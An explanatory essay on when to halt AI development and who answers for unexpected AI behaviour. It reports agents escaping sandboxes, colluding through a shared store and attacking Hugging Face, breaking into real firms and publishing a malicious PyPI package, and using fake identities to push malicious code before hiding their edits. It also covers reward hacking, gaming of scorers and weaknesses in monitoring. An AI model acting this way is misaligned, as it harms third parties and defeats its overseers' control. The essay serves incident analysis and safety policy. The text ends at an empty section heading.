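# When to Stop AI Development, and Who Answers for Unexpected AI Behaviour

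## Stopping, unexpected behaviour and responsibility: the basic terms

A halt is a decision to suspend some part of AI development: a training run, a test, a company's own use of a model, a release or an entire research programme. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called several halts in 2026 after its models did things nobody had asked for. People disagree about when a developer should halt and who may order it to. They also disagree about who is responsible for unintended harm, since one company may have trained the model, another may have deployed it and a third may have been testing it.

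Arguments about when to stop AI development and who answers for unexpected AI behaviour easily go wrong because people use the same term for different things. "Pausing training" can mean stopping one run out of dozens. "Responsible" can mean that a firm caused some damage or that it has to pay for it, and either can be true without the other.

### What a halt stops and what it leaves running

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on AI risk, describes how developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens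 or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A halt at this point stops that very expensive computation but little else. The developer keeps the half-trained weights and can resume from them, customers can still use its older models, and its researchers can keep improving the design of the next run.

Post-training then shapes the raw model for use. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL): the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused only part of its training. It paused RL on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, but continued smaller training runs and tests, partly to gather evidence on whether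 the large run could go ahead.

Developers alternate post-training with evaluation, the testing of a model's abilities and conduct. Evaluators usually run the model in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside. Stopping a test removes any danger the test itself poses, but the developer then learns nothing more about the model, and training may continue in the meantime. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI stopped the runs in its research clusters that let frontier models (its most advanced ones) execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided separately for each workload whether it could resume, and moved safety research to the new, stricter environments first.

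Before customers see a model, the developer's own staff often use it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how much this internal use can differ from use of the public product. Staff may work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may give it access to company code or the power to launch training runs. A halt to internal use ends staff access to the model, but its training can continue. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company cut off staff access to a model built for very long tasks, trained it further, added new tests and a monitoring system, and then restored limited access.

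Halting a release is the kind of stop that outsiders notice, but it may change the least inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) observes that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. A model that never reaches a customer can therefore help build its successor. If that successor helps build the next model, the process is recursive self-improvement, and halting only releases does not interrupt it.

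To stop a model that has already been released, the developer has to get it back. The definitions in the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, distinguish a withdrawal, which keeps a system in the supply chain from becoming available, from a recall, which takes back or disables a system that deployers already have. Neither is much use for open weights, because anyone can download and copy them. Even if a developer halts its whole programme, other developers can continue theirs.

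A decision to halt can follow a rule or a judgement made at the time. A stopping condition is a criterion, stated in advance, that requires someone to halt if it is met. Many such rules rest on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a policy or law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's slowdown of August 2026 involved both a rule and judgement. It came soon after the July incident, and the company also had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own policy.

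### Three kinds of unexpected behaviour

Unexpected behaviour here means anything an AI system does that the people responsible neither asked for nor predicted in that instance, even if they knew that kind of behaviour was possible. For example, a developer can know that models sometimes cheat on tests and still not predict a particular instance of it.

One kind of unexpected behaviour is an ability that nobody forecast. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual definition of an "emergent" ability, which goes back to Wei and colleagues in 2022: performance stays at the level of random guessing as models grow, then rises well above it past a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the jump may come from how performance is measured. For example, if a task has ten independent steps and only a fully correct answer counts, steady improvement on each step can look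 like a sudden jump on the whole task. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 11% of such tasks, rising to 60% at 95% per step and 90% at 99%.

The objection helps forecasters, who can extrapolate a smooth measure, but it is less useful to the owner of a computer system, because a break-in either succeeds or fails. Some jumps also remain under smooth measures, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). For instance, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two separate groups. The survey also reports that a model's error during pretraining predicts its later abilities, but that this relationship can break down completely on material unlike the training data.

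A second kind of surprise occurs when a model pursues a measured goal in an unwanted way. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as an action that scores highly on the evaluation but that developers or users did not intend. In one test, the model had to complete tasks described in separate text files, one of which was empty. The prompt mentioned that a program would loosely check for an answer to every task in the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the scoring program, found that it checked only the format, and wrote a summary of an article that did not exist. All the frontier models in the study gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the eight settings.

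When this happens during training, researchers usually call it reward hacking, though many use the two terms interchangeably. The outside evaluator METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models that exploited bugs in its scoring code showed awareness that users did not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked, so misunderstanding does not explain the behaviour well.

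The remaining kind is an action the model did not have permission to take, regardless of its score. For example, an OpenAI model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post them publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI notes that the benchmark's own instructions told entrants to post there, so the model was following one instruction while breaking another.

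A single act can belong to more than one kind. For example, a model that leaves its sandbox to steal the answers to a test is both gaming its score and exceeding its permission. The kinds are still worth distinguishing because different people can address each. The developer chooses what to reward in training, while whoever runs the model, possibly another company, decides what it can access.

### Why training surprises the people who do it

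Engineers can be surprised by a model they built, mainly because they did not write its behaviour down. Someone who wants to know what a conventional program will do can read its instructions, but a trained model has only its weights, which do not read as instructions.

Training also reinforces whatever raises the score, including behaviour the designers did not know they were scoring. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, and no test result or training statistic pointed to a cause. According to the summary of OpenAI's explanation in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a scoring model used in training had given higher marks to answers that mentioned such creatures. The trained models picked up the habit, and developers then strengthened it by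 training new models on their outputs. The same process could also reinforce a harmful habit.

Behaviour learned in training may spread to unrelated tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after RL training on data that included maths and coding problems. In every pair, the trained version gamed its tasks more often, by between 32% and 170%. The average rise was 301% in coding settings and 43% in settings unrelated to code, such as sales and customer service. Part of this may reflect skill rather than inclination, since some of the models could not get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat before RL training.

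In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) study a more troubling version, in which further training on a narrow task makes a model behave worse across a broad and uneven range of questions. They also found that the model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how well it would behave afterwards on each question. So developers might be able to avoid at least some of these surprises if they knew which internal activity to check.

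Testing catches only part of the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that test conditions never perfectly match real use, and that tests for short tasks can miss what a model does over hours or days, when each step looks acceptable but the whole sequence does not. OpenAI takes this as support for releasing models gradually and learning from what goes wrong, but it could equally be a reason to be warier of running them at all.

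### Who is involved

The developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides what to train it to do. The deployer puts the model to use and sets its task, permissions and supervision. A user gives it instructions within those limits. An evaluator tests its abilities or behaviour, and may be part of the developer or an outside organisation. Individual researchers study, train or test models for any of these bodies, usually without the authority to halt much on their own. An injured third party may have had no connection with any of them before the injury.

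One company can fill several of these roles. A developer whose staff use its new model to write code is also the deployer, its staff are the users, and if it tests the model itself, it is also the evaluator. The legal categories in the European Commission's text of the AI Act allow for this overlap. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, and a "downstream provider" may build its product on its own model. The Act's main term, "provider", is a little wider than "developer" as used here, because it also covers a company that commissions a system from someone else and puts its own name on it.

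Responsibility can also be hard to assign because one task may involve many companies. Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, says that most discussion of liability assumes a simple chain where a developer builds the system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with software tools, and she points out that agents can now hand work to agents from other companies. No human picks the combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part.

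The simple chain also omits the evaluator. A test can do damage before the model has any customers. An outside firm that runs someone else's model in its own sandbox sets the task, the permissions and the supervision, so it is the deployer for as long as the test lasts.

### Four senses of responsibility, in one invented case

Suppose a developer hires a testing firm to find out whether its new model can break into computers. One of the firm's engineers sets up a practice network of dummy servers from an old template that leaves a route to the internet open, and nobody notices. The written instructions confine the model to the practice network. The model fails to get into its target, finds the open route, enters a server belonging to a small mail-order business and copies the customer records. The business loses three days' trade cleaning up.

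The model's skill at break-ins is not very surprising, since the test was meant to measure it. The unexpected behaviour was acting outside the permission it was given. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses of "responsibility". Who is responsible for the model's action depends on which sense is meant.

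Porter and colleagues count something as having **caused the harm** if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the harm. The open route was a cause because the other conditions would not have been enough without it. Other causes include the model itself, the training that produced its skill and persistence, the developer's decision to commission the test, and the weak password on the mail-order server, if that is how the model got in. This test is easy to meet, and investigators need to be able to list every cause without accusing anybody.

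**Deserving blame** takes much more. Porter and colleagues require that the person caused the harm, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) has a similar list that begins with moral agency, which rules out the model. The engineer is the obvious candidate, but if her managers gave her one afternoon and no procedure for checking the connection, much of the blame belongs to them. Porter and colleagues warn that the nearest human tends to absorb the blame for a wider failure.

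How much blame the developer deserves depends largely on what it knew. If the model had escaped from sandboxes before and the developer kept quiet, the developer deserves a good share. If there had been no such sign, the developer can say that it did not foresee the escape, but this is only a partial excuse because the general kind of behaviour is well known. It is also possible that everyone took reasonable care and nobody deserves blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

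**Owing compensation.** The mail-order business mostly wants its money back. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) treats liability as a duty to compensate those harmed by a wrongful action, and distinguishes it from blame. Under the common-law rules of negligence that Porter and colleagues set out, the business must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss falls within the scope of the duty. The open connection helps its case against the testing firm, but a case against the developer would need some separate failing, such as hiring the firm without asking how it isolates its tests.

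A party can be liable without being personally at fault. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the cause. Typically, an employer pays for the wrongs of an employee. The testing firm could be liable for its engineer in this way. It is harder to hold the developer liable for the testing firm, because a hired firm is not an employee. The contract between the two companies may settle which of them finally bears the cost, but the mail-order business never signed it and in most cases cannot sue on it.

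**Having a duty to prevent the next accident.** Porter and colleagues call this sense role-responsibility. It comes with a job and concerns what happens next, while the other three senses concern the accident that has already happened. A safety manager who joins the testing firm a week after the break-in didn't cause it, deserves no blame and owes nobody money, but she may have a duty from her first day to make sure that the next sandbox is sealed. Porter and colleagues say that such a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. An engineer who must both finish on schedule and refuse to start until the network is safe has conflicting duties.

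*What's my role?* lists some ways duties fail: nobody has the duty, two parties have it, or the person who has it does not know. All of them could happen here. The developer might assume that the firm watches the model's network traffic, while the firm assumes that the developer does. A better contract would name who checks the connection before each run and who watches the run, and would let either company stop the test at once. The testing firm can cut the connection but has no say over the developer's other work. Without a government order, only the developer can decide whether what happened is also a reason to halt the model's training or internal use.

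## What AI agents did without permission in 2026, and who controlled each test

The best-documented unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026 took place during tests of how well a model can break into computers. An evaluator gives the agent a target and tells it to attack. To learn the most the model can do, the evaluator also switches off the classifiers, separate programs that screen a released model's work and block dangerous requests. The sandbox is then the main protection for everyone outside the test. OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox. A testing firm called Irregular left a sandbox connected to the internet by mistake, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave its agents internet access on purpose.

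### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems that run Hugging Face, a service that hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

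The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to get a secret string of text, the flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the instructions allowed only the specified flaw and said any other approach would fail. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both research organisations, and OpenAI let them work on its premises for six days. The benchmark's creators say 30–40% of the tasks have no solution, and in OpenAI's tests no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

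OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages in a software store they all used. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and some began handing out assignments. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly took part. The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of scope and unethical, but thought it would help the group's research into cheating. At least one stayed out because it judged the activity malicious. A reader discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong asked for that agent's name so that people could honour it.

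Accounts differ on why the agents chose Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained that way. On this reading, hundreds of agents attacked another company to get round a check that OpenAI had not switched on. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's postmortem, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which fits either account.

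OpenAI had several chances to anticipate this. In May, agents in its training runs could not complete some tasks because they could not reach the files they needed, and they began leaving each other notes in the software store. By 26 May some had reached the internet through the store, and around that time an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The on-call staff traced it to the test and found the message board, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The activity continued until 4 July, when the agents' traffic knocked the store out of service. OpenAI then took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet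 again a day later.

According to OpenAI's report, on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The on-call staff had found it more than a week earlier. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

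Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut off the attackers on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged a separate break-in by agents into OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside its network, and on 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably dealing with the same incident.

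OpenAI blames both its security and its models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The technical report attributes the actions to impossible tasks, models working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that diverted them from their tasks. It calls this combination "rare and unexpected", which is hard to reconcile with its own timeline, since all three were present in the training runs in May. OpenAI also reviewed the training and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had become more frequent as training progressed. In some cases the training had rewarded this behaviour.

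The outside investigators could not check the part of this account most relevant to OpenAI's own fault. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with them. Those terms excluded the events in May, the origins of the behaviour in training, the quality of the safeguards and OpenAI's response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes the narrow window. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

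The volume of transcripts was also a difficulty. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300, most of them extremely long, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They write that they cannot rule out that it lied to them.

### The tests that Irregular built

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation, with three organisations affected in total. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to find hidden data on another machine. Irregular had built the environments. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet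 access, which was false because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to continue the attack. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

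A second review raised both the number of known incidents and their apparent severity. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and says it found nothing else as serious. The later assessment also says that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July account does not mention.

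Anthropic also changed its account of the cause. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model). The models had said they believed they were in a simulation, and Anthropic believed them. It withdrew this view in a later assessment and now refers to biased reasoning and recklessness. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

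These experiments also weaken the most reassuring detail in the July report, that the research model stopped on its own. It kept attacking in most re-runs, so Anthropic thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

The revision affects how fault is divided between the two companies. If a false prompt simply misled the models, most of the fault lies in how the companies set up the test. If Mythos 5 would have gone ahead on anything short of proof, some of the fault lies with the developer that trained it.

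Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that its engineers chose a fictional company name that turned out to match a real domain, which it attributes to "human oversight". It says that the instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target, and that the models went beyond those addresses without being told to. Anthropic says that none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both statements can be true, since an evaluator can give a model one address without ruling out others. Irregular adds that the real site had poor security and that most frontier models could have broken into it easily. It also says that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, which may help explain why nobody checked the connection.

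Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic's, got online and compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. All three developers attributed this to a misconfiguration. Irregular replied that it was not a "sandbox escape", which is true only because nothing was containing the models.

Irregular has not said how many incidents there were. It gives a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but not the number of simulations. It argues that the public disclosures are not materially separate because they all concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. Anthropic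 wrote in its July report that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Irregular's claim.

### The UK institute's test on the open internet

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two practice networks. The institute had left internet access open so that agents could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs acted against real people or organisations.

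In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on an alert person.

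AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going out of scope, and no prompt told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The mistaken prompts cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, because it also occurred in some runs where agents had everything they needed for the intended solution. AISI can't yet say when, or how far, the models understood that their targets were real.

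Anthropic stopped all its own cyber tests on 23 July, two days before this activity began. AISI's security staff noticed suspicious traffic and shut the runs down on 28 July, and Anthropic published its reasons for stopping its tests on 30 July.

The table compares who controlled what, according to the organisations' own accounts.

| | OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models | AISI's runs |
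|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | OpenAI, using an outside benchmark | Irregular designed the scenario; Anthropic's prompt described the conditions | AISI |
| Who built the environment | OpenAI | Irregular | AISI |
| How the agents got online | They broke through OpenAI's controls | Through a connection that neither company knew was open | AISI allowed it |
| Who was watching | OpenAI's security monitoring and on-call staff | Nobody in real time | AISI's general security monitoring |
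| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, from old records | AISI's security team |
| When those affected heard | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July | Anthropic notified the first three organisations on 27 July, though one proved hard to reach | AISI told GitHub before publishing |
| When the public heard | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | 30 July | 4 August |
| Where each party places the fault | OpenAI: its controls and its models' training | Anthropic: the set-up, later its models too. Irregular: the choice of name and the internet controls | AISI: its test design and the agent's persistence |

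OpenAI and AISI each filled nearly every role in their own tests, so neither could blame a contractor. In the Irregular tests, one party told the model it was offline, another ran the network, and neither checked whether that was true.

### How far the 8% figure goes

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 14% if the runs are treated as independent trials. They were not independent, so the real uncertainty is wider. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI also says most of the 19 unsanctioned actions it counted came from a single line of activity by one agent.

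The average also hides large differences between models. Mythos 5 had incidents in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their combined 44. If AISI had given Mythos 5 a smaller share of the runs, the headline rate would probably have been lower, even if every model had behaved the same way.

These percentages don't carry over to ordinary use. AISI switched off the classifiers, told the agents to attack something and gave them a hard task that some judged impossible to solve legitimately. Most customers do none of this. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions that customers get, and the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI was measuring its own safeguards, but the size of the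 drop suggests that the conditions matter a great deal.

A low rate can still produce many incidents if people use a model often enough. Nobody has measured the rate in ordinary use, but if it were ten thousand times lower than in AISI's test, about eight tasks in every million would still go wrong in this way.

Simulation is a safer way to study such behaviour because it can't hurt outsiders. Anthropic recreated elements of its incidents in simulated tests. In one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic cautions that doubts about its set-up make it hard to know how worrying the lower rate is.

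Simulated results are also hard to interpret because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have held back on the real internet, but Mythos 5 took harmful actions there after wrongly stating that it was in a simulation.

### Late and partial reporting

Almost everything known about these incidents comes from the organisations that ran the tests. Their reports are good evidence that the behaviour is possible, but much weaker evidence of how common it is. The detailed ones let outsiders follow what happened day by day. Anthropic found its first three cases because it went looking, so a developer that reports no incidents may only have searched less. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 incidents involving the big developers'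 agents, including escapes from test environments, faked results and actions that users did not want. Calculating a rate would also require a count of all the runs in which nothing happened.

The victims often could not have reported the intrusions, and the first two companies Anthropic reached had not noticed them. Anthropic's own delay came almost entirely from not looking. The earliest of its first three incidents dated from April, but once the review began, Anthropic identified all three in one day and took three more days to send the notices. The January breach went unnoticed for about seven months.

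Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems but did not learn whose agents had carried it out until a week after the attack ended. In the Irregular cases, neither the firm nor its customers have said publicly whether they notified any regulator, according to The Record.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, METR's staff could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the internal model behind most of the attack, and the terms of the investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter cited the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, as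 an example to follow, and suggested that legislation could make such access compulsory for serious incidents.

Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement as an excellent precedent. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and they admit that this affected their judgement in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. Anthropic has since signed a broader agreement with METR. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information.

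## Arguments about when research should stop

After finding the agents' message board in June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Whether that was reasonable depends on what they should have inferred about the agents from the discovery, and on how much risk to outsiders the test justified.

### What one surprise shows

Surprising behaviour is evidence about a model, and probability theory can be used to calculate how strong that evidence is. In an invented example, a developer thinks before testing that there is a 1% chance its new model is broadly disposed to exceed its permissions. A model with that disposition would break out of a given test 50% of the time. A model without it would do so 2% of the time, because instructions can be confusing and sandboxes can leak.

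The model breaks out. Out of 10,000 models like this one, 100 would have the disposition, and 50 of those would break out. The other 9,900 would lack it, but 198 of those would break out anyway. So 50 of the 248 models that break out, or about 20%, have the disposition. The developer would be wrong to treat the incident as proof of the disposition, since the model still probably lacks it, but the disposition is now about 20 times as likely as it was before the incident.

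The result depends heavily on how often a well-behaved model would do the same thing. If the test had a misleading prompt, like the one that told Anthropic's models they were offline, perhaps 20% of well-behaved models would break out, and the probability would rise only from 1% to 2.5%, so it mattered a great deal whether the false prompt explained what Mythos 5 did. The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who began at 10% would end up at 74% after the original incident, so two people can agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether to halt.

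A second breakout would raise the developer's estimate from 20% to about 86%, but only if it were independent of the first. A breakout in which the agent uses the same hole in the sandbox, or follows instructions left by an earlier agent, would raise it much less. Starting from 20%, five clean tests of the same kind would bring the estimate back to just under 1%, provided the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere.

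### How many clean runs it takes

Showing that a failure is rare takes far more testing. By the statistical rule of three, after n independent runs without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has only a 5% chance of getting through about 3,000 runs without a failure, so it takes about 3,000 clean runs to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. If one run fails along the way, the total rises to about 4,700. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs, and an agent's run can last for days.

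The runs also have to resemble the conditions the developer cares about. Three thousand repeats of one scenario are good evidence about that scenario but little evidence about anything else.

Clean test runs are not reliable evidence of safe behaviour in use if the model can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests and behaves carefully whenever it does. Of 3,000 clean runs, only about 30 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and 30 clean runs support no stronger claim than a failure rate below 10%. The developer also doesn't know which 30 they are. If the model recognises every test, running more of them doesn't help, and the developer needs tests that look exactly like ordinary work or other evidence, such as the model's internal activity. Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in use, which may be true of Opus 5, since it misbehaved when it recognised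 that it was in a simulation.

### Weighing expected harm against expected benefit

The simplest rule is to stop when expected harm exceeds expected benefit, with each outcome weighted by its probability. In the invented example, the chance of a breakout in the next test was about 2.5% before the incident and 12% after it. If a breakout costs outsiders $50 million on average and the results of the next test are worth $3 million, the expected harm rises from about $1.2 million to $5.8 million. Under this rule, the developer should have run the test before the incident but should not run it now. If a better sandbox cut the chance of a breakout to 1%, the test would be worth running again.

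In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the same reasoning to all of AI development. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would cut everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

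The 97% depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33%. The calculation also counts only people already alive. Giving weight to future generations makes the loss from extinction far greater, and Bostrom notes that even very long delays can then be worthwhile if they lower the risk. He leaves that view for later work and says his results do not by themselves imply a policy.

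Some readers are unconvinced by the disclaimer. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicts that people will quote the calculation to support acceleration even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. The reply there is that the interests of existing people are one part of a fuller ethical view and worth studying separately. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it means nobody should use the 97% as a stopping rule.

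### Waiting when a decision can't be undone

A comparison of expected values made today leaves out what the developer might know next year. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed why this matters for irreversible decisions. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He found that a planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner has no particular dislike of risk.

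Publishing a model's weights is just as hard to undo. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing now brings a gain of 2 in the first year. After that, there is an 80% chance that the weights prove harmless and bring a further gain of 10, and a 20% chance that they prove dangerous and cause a loss of 30. Publishing now has an expected value of 2 + 8 − 6 = 4, which is better than never publishing. But if the developer can wait a year and find out whether the weights are dangerous, it will publish only harmless ones, and its expected value rises to 8. It gives up the first year's gain of 2 and avoids an expected loss of 6.

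Economists call the value of the information gained by waiting the quasi-option value. Irreversible steps can still be justified when this value is counted. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher wanted planners to count irreversibility as a cost and weigh it against the benefits as usual. In the example, a first-year gain above 6 would justify publishing at once. If the developer would know no more in a year than it does now, waiting is worth only 2, and it should publish. OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise says that delay gains nothing when ignorance cannot be resolved.

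The case for pausing AI development depends heavily on what researchers can learn during the pause. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that becomes available without a project from information that only the project can produce. Biologists can study a forest's plants without felling it, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. When only development can produce the information, the case for some development is stronger. AI research involves both kinds of information. During a pause, researchers can still study existing models, but not larger ones that nobody has trained.

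Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest when researchers can work on the actual system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He describes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because very fast progress requires only a short wait and very slow progress makes waiting pointless. The plan assumes that developers can study a dangerous system without letting it act on the world. The incidents of July 2026 are evidence against that assumption, because the agents did their damage during testing.

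### People who never agreed to the risk

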